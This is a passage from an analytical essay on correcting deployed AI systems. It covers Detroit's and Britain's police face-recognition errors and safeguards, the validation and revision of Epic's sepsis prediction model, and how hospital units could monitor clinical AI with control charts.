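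International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) begins its account of the query with the remote worker's answer. The causes of the other later incidents are not public, but the NTSB may explain some of them. It opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and is examining the 12 January incident and similar ones in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Its preliminary account of 3 March gave no probable cause, and the investigation was still open in November. Koopman expected the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months, so its report may not appear until early 2028.

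## Police face recognition in Detroit and Britain

Police forces in Detroit and Britain look for suspects with face-recognition software that outside companies built. Unlike Waymo, which could rewrite its own software, they can't retrain the model. They can change the software's settings, tighten the rules for acting on its results or buy a different product. After a wrongful arrest, Detroit tightened its rules and kept its software. British police leaders changed a setting to reduce a known bias, then changed it back the following month.

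A search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares it with a database of photos of known people, gives each comparison a similarity score, and lists the most similar faces as candidates. In Britain, an operator verifies the matches and passes them to investigating officers, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The software can miss a person whose photo is in the database, or match the image to somebody else. If the culprit has no photo in the database, every candidate is wrong.

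### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. According to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024), face recognition software had picked out his driving-licence photo as a likely match for a shoplifter. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported case of a false face match leading to a wrongful arrest.

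The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, mostly blamed what happened after the match. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled a judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application. It also alleged that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in its risks.

In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the real carjacker was not visibly pregnant. At the time of the settlement, Detroit had three publicly known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, and the ACLU of Michigan noted that all three people were Black.

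Photo line-ups made the problem worse. Police would put the software's candidate in a line-up and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. The software had chosen that person from a large database for looking like the culprit, so the witness was likely to pick the same person. Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public that police had in effect used a computer to create "a rigged lineup". The match and the identification could both come from a single chance resemblance, even though they looked like separate pieces of evidence.

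### What the settlement changed

Detroit settled in June 2024, paying Williams $300,000 and admitting no liability. The terms appear in an attachment to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Detroit's police must now:

- have independent, reliable evidence before they arrest someone or request a warrant, since a face match combined with a line-up identification is not enough;
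- have independent evidence against a person before putting them in a photo line-up, and keep any photo that came from a face search out of it;
- show line-up photos one at a time, only to people who saw the culprit in person, with an officer in charge who doesn't know which photo is the suspect's;
- train detectives in how the software works, what makes a match unreliable, and why it is less accurate for people with darker skin;
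- audit past cases in which a face search led to an arrest or a warrant.

The audit had to start with searches logged in February 2017, cover arrests and warrants up to August 2023, and finish within 180 days. Police had to notify the prosecutor of any case in which they had relied only on a match, or on a match and a line-up. The ACLU (2024) noted that prosecutors might then pass the information to defence lawyers. The new rules are corrective action, while the audit could lead to the correction of failures nobody had yet noticed.

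Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match before an investigator receives it, and two commanders must approve any arrest that follows. The examiners must report the quality of the probe image and how many other photos of the candidate the database holds. The number of photos could help expose a false match. If the database has five photos of a man and only one resembles the culprit, he is probably the wrong man. Police may use face searches only for violent crimes and serious home invasions, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify.

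No term requires Detroit to replace or adjust the software. I think it was reasonable to fix police procedures first. Even an excellent model can produce a false match when the culprit isn't in the database, and the evidence rule protects anyone wrongly matched, whatever caused the error. But the rule doesn't reduce the number of false matches, so the protection depends on officers following it every time.

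The department had already changed its policies on face searches and line-ups after Woodruff's arrest, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The settlement mainly made such changes hard to undo. For four years Detroit may not weaken the protections, and the federal court can enforce them until June 2028.

It is harder to tell whether the rules have prevented wrongful arrests. The department must give its oversight board weekly figures on searches and leads, and report any confirmed breaches of policy, but these reports don't show how many leads pointed to the wrong person. Only three cases were publicly known before the settlement, so even two years without another would be weak evidence that the rules work. Repeating the audit on arrests made since 2024 would be a better test, because it would show how often police still relied on a match and a line-up.

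The settlement also binds only Detroit. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, October 2026) describes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, where police had treated candidate matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

### One threshold and two kinds of error

British police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photos. The software returns only candidates that score above a threshold. If police raise the threshold, it returns fewer wrong people but misses more of the right ones.

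The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both effects for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The laboratory tested the database's software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, with photos of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 photos. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had another photo in the test database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not.

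When the right person was among the images searched and no threshold applied, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Its weakness was offering wrong candidates when the person was absent. At a threshold of 0.80, it did this in 5.5% of such searches for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

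Suppose police run 2,000 searches for Black women and 2,000 for white women. In each group, 1,000 of the women are in the database and 1,000 are not. These numbers are invented, but applying the laboratory's error rates to them gives:

| Threshold | Black women missed | White women missed | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 99 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
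| 0.85 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 14 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 11 | 385 | 32 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 5 | 716 | 149 |

A false match here is a search that returns at least one candidate when the woman searched for isn't in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds three more of the Black women who are in the database but adds 617 false matches. For white women, it finds nine more and adds 148 false matches.

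The same threshold affects the groups differently because the software is worse at telling Black women apart. When the woman being searched for was not in the database, the top candidate, always a wrong match, scored above 0.70 in 72% of searches for Black women and 15% of searches for white women. Police could equalise the false-match rates by giving each group its own threshold, but they would have to classify people by race and sex before every search.

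A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the false matches in the test but introduced a different inequality. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A false match may bring an innocent person under suspicion, whereas a missed match leaves the person the police are looking for unidentified, which mostly harms victims and the public.

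Reports of a hundredfold difference between Black and white women come from comparing their false match rates at a threshold of 0.80. That figure is imprecise because the white women's rate of 0.1% probably reflects about one false match. The difference is still clear, and it also appears at the lower thresholds, where false matches were common in both groups.

The National Physical Laboratory observed that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears among the candidates more than the software's bias does. It recalculated its results using the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. White men made up about 69% of the people arrested and, at a threshold of 0.70, 29% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, the largest share of any group. Black women made up 1% of the people arrested and 9% of the wrong candidates. Both the mix of searches and the software's bias therefore affect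 who is wrongly listed.

### Police leaders raise the threshold, then lower it

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but police leaders reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey report these events in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on the council's documents.

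Forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces said "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.90 found 92% of the people in the database and produced no false matches. If the higher threshold worked as well as that on real images, and 14% of searches returned a match, then about 15% of the people police were looking for were in the database. At the old threshold, about 41 of every 56 searches that returned something would have offered only wrong people. By raising the threshold, the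 police would have lost about one correct match in every 100 searches.

But the forces may have been right. The laboratory's photos were generally good, but real probe images are often blurred, dark or taken from above. A poor image lowers the score of the right person too, so a high threshold could have removed many correct matches. The laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

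Police could have investigated this by rerunning past searches at several thresholds and counting the correct and false matches, using only searches where other evidence had later established who the person was. An intermediate threshold might have kept most of the correct matches. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 was far better than 0.90 at finding people and still produced few false matches, though the best threshold for real images could be different.

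The British police leaders restored a bias that they had already measured and reduced, whereas OpenAI launched GPT-4o without having measured its sycophancy. Such a decision can be defensible if the available fix does more harm than the fault, other safeguards limit the damage, and a better fix is coming. The forces made all three arguments in some form. But a count of lost leads is poor evidence that the fix did more harm, because it counts the removal of a false match as a lost lead.

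The decision was also made without outside scrutiny. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, called the bias "concerning" and "in-built".

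### How much the human check can do

The forces' main defence is that officers, not the software, make the decisions. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review every result before anyone acts on it. According to the National Physical Laboratory, more than one officer typically assesses the candidate matches. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

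That record offers limited reassurance, because a wrongful arrest can be traced to a search only if somebody recorded the search. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that police did not always log their use of face recognition, and that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks. The source for both findings here is CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

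Critics argue that the people who check matches tend to defer to the software. The task also makes deference likely, because an officer sees a face that the software has selected from millions for its resemblance to the suspect. Like the witnesses in Detroit, the officer may be looking at someone who really does resemble the suspect but is a different person. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records or DNA, is a stronger check, and Detroit's rules now require independent evidence before an arrest.

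Human checking can also leave the inequality in place. In the example above, a threshold of 0.70 produced 716 false matches for Black women and 149 for white women. If officers wrongly accepted 2% of these, about 14 Black women and 3 white women would be wrongly suspected. The check would prevent nearly all the wrongful suspicion, but a Black woman would still be almost five times as likely as a white woman to be wrongly suspected. The laboratory did not test how well officers detect false matches, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

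A false match may make a suspect of someone in the database, but it doesn't harm the person in the probe image, as the laboratory pointed out. The person wrongly matched may never learn that a search took place, and so can't complain or help the police count their errors. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, so some of the people at risk of a false match should not have been in the database.

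Pete Fussey, who had reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that false matches divert police resources. I find the critics' case stronger on the evidence available in 2024. The forces had shown that the higher threshold gave them less to investigate, but not that it led them to identify fewer culprits.

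Police could have responded more cautiously by pausing use of the national database. Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people passing a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing the national database would have been more disruptive, because forces across Britain use it to investigate past crimes.

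### Waiting for a new algorithm

The Home Office has chosen to replace Cognitec's model with one from IDEMIA. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the database was running software released in 2020, although Cognitec had since issued several newer versions. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the new model.

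In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026. On 4 November 2026 it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that forces would be able to adopt it "from next year". By then, more than two years will have passed since police chiefs learned of the bias.

Police have continued to run many face recognition searches. In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. CaraComp reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The Home Office and the chiefs' council have refused to say which threshold the national database uses. The 74% may include searches of other databases, but it suggests that police have not returned to the threshold that produced matches in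 only 14% of searches.

The Home Office describes the new algorithm as highly accurate and "without bias". It had earlier made the more careful claim that the algorithm had no statistically significant bias. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's false-match rates also showed no statistically significant difference between groups, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. The new algorithm may well be much fairer, but its fairness in use will depend on the threshold police choose and the images they search with.

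A better model won't correct poor records or excessive trust in matches, and officers may check a more accurate system less carefully. In August 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that the regulator's audits of five police forces had found weaker compliance with data protection law in searches of stored images than in live face recognition. The regulator called for better record keeping, training and senior oversight.

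The government has also promised a law requiring independent tests for bias, a binding code of practice and a new watchdog. If a force failed to comply, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology.

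## The Epic sepsis model in US hospitals

Epic Systems makes the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. It also supplies a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals couldn't retrain the first version, released in 2018, just as police can't change the face-recognition software they use. Hospitals could move the alert threshold, choose who saw the alerts or switch them off.

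Epic built that version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies inputs such as vital signs and laboratory results by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee governing clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital, explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan used a threshold of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

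With a threshold that low, most alerts would be false even if the scores were accurate. Of 100 patients who correctly score 6, 94 will not develop sepsis in the next six hours. One clinician told MedCity News (2021) that the warning "is this patient septic?" appeared two or three times a day and distressed nurses, who wondered whether they were failing the patient. Frequent false alerts also cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to any alerts.

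### Michigan switches the alerts off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported that there were far too many. The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the excess to distribution shift. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model raised spurious alerts. Singh co-wrote the letter.

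Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses were right about the volume of alerts. They applied Michigan's threshold to scores from four health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

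Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. But if the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, from 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker, or whom the model misjudged. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts can't show which explanation is right, and they describe distribution shift only as a possible cause.

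The committee didn't need to know the cause before acting. The nurses were overloaded, and hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong response to a patient with COVID-19. A pause was also quick and easy to reverse. OpenAI had similar reasons for rolling back GPT-4o before it knew which change had made the model sycophantic.

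### The model before the pandemic

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, covering 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Distribution shift could not explain what they found in these older records.

The Michigan researchers measured how well the model ranked patients, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

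Halamka and Cerrato, in *Learning from AI's Failures*, quote the study's main counts, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 5% of those it didn't flag, so an alert was only weak evidence of sepsis.

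Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. These 183 were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, although some press reports described them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed.

### Epic's objections

Epic said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first. According to the company's statement in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the threshold they used was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards should have a higher one.

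This doesn't refute the main finding, because the AUROC measures performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but could only have increased the share of patients missed. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the threshold evaluated was the one Michigan had adopted and was within Epic's suggested range.

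Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes correspondence in which Epic also complained that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their patients, had ignored two published studies and had defined sepsis differently. Calibration would not have raised the AUROC much, because adjusting the scores normally leaves patients in the same order.

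The objection about definitions is stronger. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later tested one version of Epic's revised model on one set of patients and got an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but he thought that definition was wrong for a hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that staff had already recognised.

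Later research supported Singh's criticism. The original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when University of Michigan researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described the lower score as no better than a coin toss.

A study of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Michigan's is a teaching hospital with very ill patients, so its result does not show that the model failed everywhere. However, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported poor results in two county emergency departments.

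Finally, Epic argued that the model could have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a real benefit, since Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each of these patients, and to keep taking the alerts seriously.

### What a hospital could change

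A hospital with these results could raise the alert threshold to reduce alert fatigue, but the model would then miss more patients with sepsis, and at Michigan it already missed two-thirds of them. Sending the alerts to different people, such as a rapid response team, looks more promising. Over the study period, the model flagged about 22 new patients a day at Michigan. Between two and three of them had sepsis, and about one patient every two days had sepsis that staff would treat late. If those alerts are spread across every ward, they interrupt many nurses who will rarely see a correct one. A rapid response team with enough staff might manage 22 assessments a day and get better at judging the alerts.

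The best evidence that the model could help comes from a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, in Cleveland, where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful interventions. Evidently, a weak model can still be useful in the right workflow. But a trial in one emergency department is weak evidence about patients who develop sepsis after days on a ward.

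Switching off the alerts ends the fatigue, but the hospital then misses the patients whom only the model would have caught. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals switched the alerts off, while doctors at others ignored them. Ignored alerts are worse, because the hospital still appears to have a working safeguard. Michigan's pause was temporary, and it was using the original model for alerts again before it introduced Epic's revised version in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers had published their results. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, which may make it hard for a hospital to go without a system.

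The remaining option was to press the vendor. Epic pointed out that administrators could see the full formula, but seeing the weights did not allow a hospital to change them. One customer's private complaint would also have limited influence on a company that supplied the model to 170 customers. A published study was harder to ignore. In October 2022, sixteen months after the Michigan paper, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic was revising the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

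The company also adopted a new definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires both suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. An Epic spokesperson, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed its first model. Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, after Epic's training data ended but two years before Epic released the model.

### Local training and its results

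The revised model combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Dutta and colleagues describe how Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, followed Epic's recommendation to train it locally. Epic specified the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. They then ran it for nearly six months in 2024, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians.

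This means the deployer can now retrain the model if its patients change, without waiting for Epic, though it still can't redesign the model. It also needs people who can do the retraining. An editorial published with the Michigan study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate such models, and warned that hospitals might find it impossible to check more complex ones.

The largest evaluation is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at which each system's model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

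| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Flagged patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The original model, running in the background, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The revised version was better at every site and every threshold. It kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Because both versions scored the same patients, the comparison is strong evidence that changing the model helped.

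A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Catching 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan required a threshold of 14, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer there.

The 60% also leaves out some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the model gives no usable warning for those patients, a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of all cases.

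High AUROCs may partly reflect how many easy cases a hospital sees. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, among whom sepsis is much harder to distinguish. A threshold score of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alerts. It caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

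Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the usual way of testing these models overstates their performance. Most studies compare each patient's highest score with whether that patient developed sepsis. But staff receive alerts throughout a stay and need to know whether sepsis is coming soon. They tested the revised model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 when judged by patient, with six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

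Locally trained versions have done better on similar tests. Mass General Brigham's had an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, and those in the four-system study had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. Local training may explain much of the difference, but the studies calculated their figures differently. Even in the four-system study, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within twelve hours.

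Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the alert burden. At Tufts, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. If a patient triggers a false alert at 8 a.m. and begins to develop sepsis at 2 p.m., the system cannot alert staff until 4 p.m., missing the hours when a warning would be most useful. Silencing would do less harm if the first alert put the patient on a watch list, because staff would then keep checking. Measured over a whole stay, between one in eight and one in four alerts in the four-system study were for a patient who went on to develop sepsis.

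Better predictions don't necessarily save lives, and none of these three studies measured whether they did. Dutta and colleagues mention one study of the original model in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alerts began. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

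Many hospitals have not adopted the improved model. By August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. When a 2026 review of studies of Epic's models reported inconsistent results, the company told TechTarget that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. This is a fair defence of the current model, but it offers less reassurance to patients in hospitals that still use the original.

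### Whether clinicians can catch the errors

A nurse or doctor decides how to respond to an alert. Regulators often rely on this human check, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, call it a flawed solution because it makes clinicians the final guarantors of an AI system's safety when their time and attention are already at their limits. They give the example of a doctor who sees a harmless thyroid cyst that an AI tool classifies as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's classification could lead to needless treatment, while overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool was right.

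Epic's original model made careful checking especially difficult. At Michigan, a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would have been right about 88% of the time, so staff learned from experience to ignore the alerts, including the few that mattered. The model also missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. Clinicians had no alert to review for these patients and had to recognise the sepsis themselves, which might have been harder if they took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

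Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest team meetings and bedside screening by nurses to make it easier to separate true alerts from false ones. These would probably improve decisions about individual patients, but they would take more of clinicians' time, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues say is already short.

Finlayson and colleagues propose a better approach that asks less of each clinician. They want clinicians to report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement, while a governance team monitors the model and decides what to do. This worked at Michigan in 2020. Nurses reported that there were too many alerts, without having to establish which were wrong or why, and the committee had the authority to switch them off.

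Such reports reveal excess alerts much more reliably than missing ones. Nurses noticed within weeks that alerts had surged. The model had been missing most sepsis cases since before the pandemic, but the number it missed became clear only after a review of 38,455 hospitalisations.

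## A hospital unit for monitoring and updating AI

Michigan's hospital learned how many sepsis cases its model was missing only because researchers decided to study it. Feng and colleagues propose making such checks routine by giving each hospital an "AI-QI" unit (QI stands for quality improvement) to monitor its clinical AI models continuously and organise the response when one gets worse. Single departments usually run a hospital's quality-improvement projects, but an AI-QI unit would work across departments because it needs clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and the models' developers.

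### From alarm to correction

Feng and colleagues illustrate the routine with a hypothetical tool that forecasts a patient's mean arterial pressure (average blood pressure) from the current pressure and heart rate. The tool warns staff if it forecasts a pressure below 65 mmHg within the next 15 minutes. The unit keeps one control chart for each input and a third for the forecast errors.

In their simulation, one new patient arrives at each time step. At time 30, the patients' average starting pressure shifts slightly, and the link between the inputs and the later pressure shifts more. The alarm goes off at time 35, five patients later. In a real hospital, the delay also depends on how soon staff learn each patient's outcome. That takes 15 minutes for this tool but much longer for many others. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking how well it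 predicts survival at five days, as an early sign of trouble.

Each of the three charts was set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the charts were independent, the chance of a false alarm on at least one would be about 14%, and a hospital with dozens of models would have far more charts. The unit therefore has to limit the total number of false alarms, or its staff will start to ignore alarms, as some doctors did with sepsis alerts.

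After an alarm, the unit looks for the cause with a fishbone (cause-and-effect) diagram. The fish's head represents the drop in performance, and each bone represents a category of possible causes. For the blood-pressure tool, the categories could be changes in how often low pressure occurs, in the inputs, or in the link between inputs and outcomes. The unit can divide these further, for example by grouping signals from the same device, since a faulty monitor could distort them all.

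The right correction depends on the cause. If a new disease has changed how patients' blood pressure behaves, and the unit expects the change to last, it will probably have to update the model. If the hospital's record system has started storing a measurement in different units, the unit should repair the data instead. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting technical errors in information systems can sometimes restore a model's performance. The diagram only lists possible causes, so the unit could test them with replays, for instance by converting last week's measurements back to the old units and running the model again.

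Finally, the unit has to check each update, because it can make the model worse. Feng and colleagues describe statistical procedures that accept a proposed update only if it passes a test. They also warn that a model can meet a guarantee about average performance over several years and still perform badly for some groups of patients or in some months.

### A worked control chart

Suppose 400 patients a month have the condition that a tool looks for, and the tool's documented miss rate is 5%. The hospital should expect 20 misses a month, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. A common rule sets the alarm limit three standard deviations above the expected number, at about 33. A month with 34 misses would therefore raise an alarm, but a month with 27 would not, although that is about a third more than expected. If the tool is still working as documented, chance alone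 will cause a false alarm in roughly one month in 500.

This is a Shewhart chart, which tests each month separately and so is slow to detect a modest but lasting decline. If the true miss rate rose to 7%, the hospital would expect 28 misses a month, and each month would have only about a 14% chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 34. The alarm would take seven months on average, during which the tool would miss about 56 more patients than at the earlier rate.

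A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects such a decline sooner by adding up small excesses. To look for a rise from 20 misses to 28, the hospital subtracts the midpoint, 24, from each month's count and adds the difference to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. Suppose the hospital raises the alarm when the total exceeds 12:

| Month | Misses | Misses minus 24 | Running total |
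| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 26 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 16 |

The alarm comes in month 5, although no month came close to 34. With these settings, both charts would give a false alarm about once in 40 years, but the CUSUM chart would detect a rise to 7% after about four months on average, compared with seven for the other chart.

The chart's reliability depends on how accurate the expected miss rate is. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that hospitals often have to estimate a model's normal performance, whereas many monitoring methods assume it is known exactly. If the tool's normal miss rate at this hospital were 6%, the CUSUM chart would raise an alarm about every 14 months even if nothing had changed. The hospital also has to find the misses, which may mean reviewing the records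 of patients the tool didn't flag.

### A change in the patients or in the disease

A hospital can't tell from an alarm about misses whether the model has become worse at detecting any particular kind of case. Suppose the model misses 2% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. With 250 severe and 150 mild cases a month, it misses 5 + 15 = 20. If an awareness campaign brings in more people with early symptoms and the mix becomes 50 severe and 350 mild cases, it misses 1 + 35 = 36, though it detects each kind as well as before. If the mix instead stays at 250 severe and 150 mild, but a new form of the disease makes the model miss 20% of mild cases, it misses 5 + 30 = 35.

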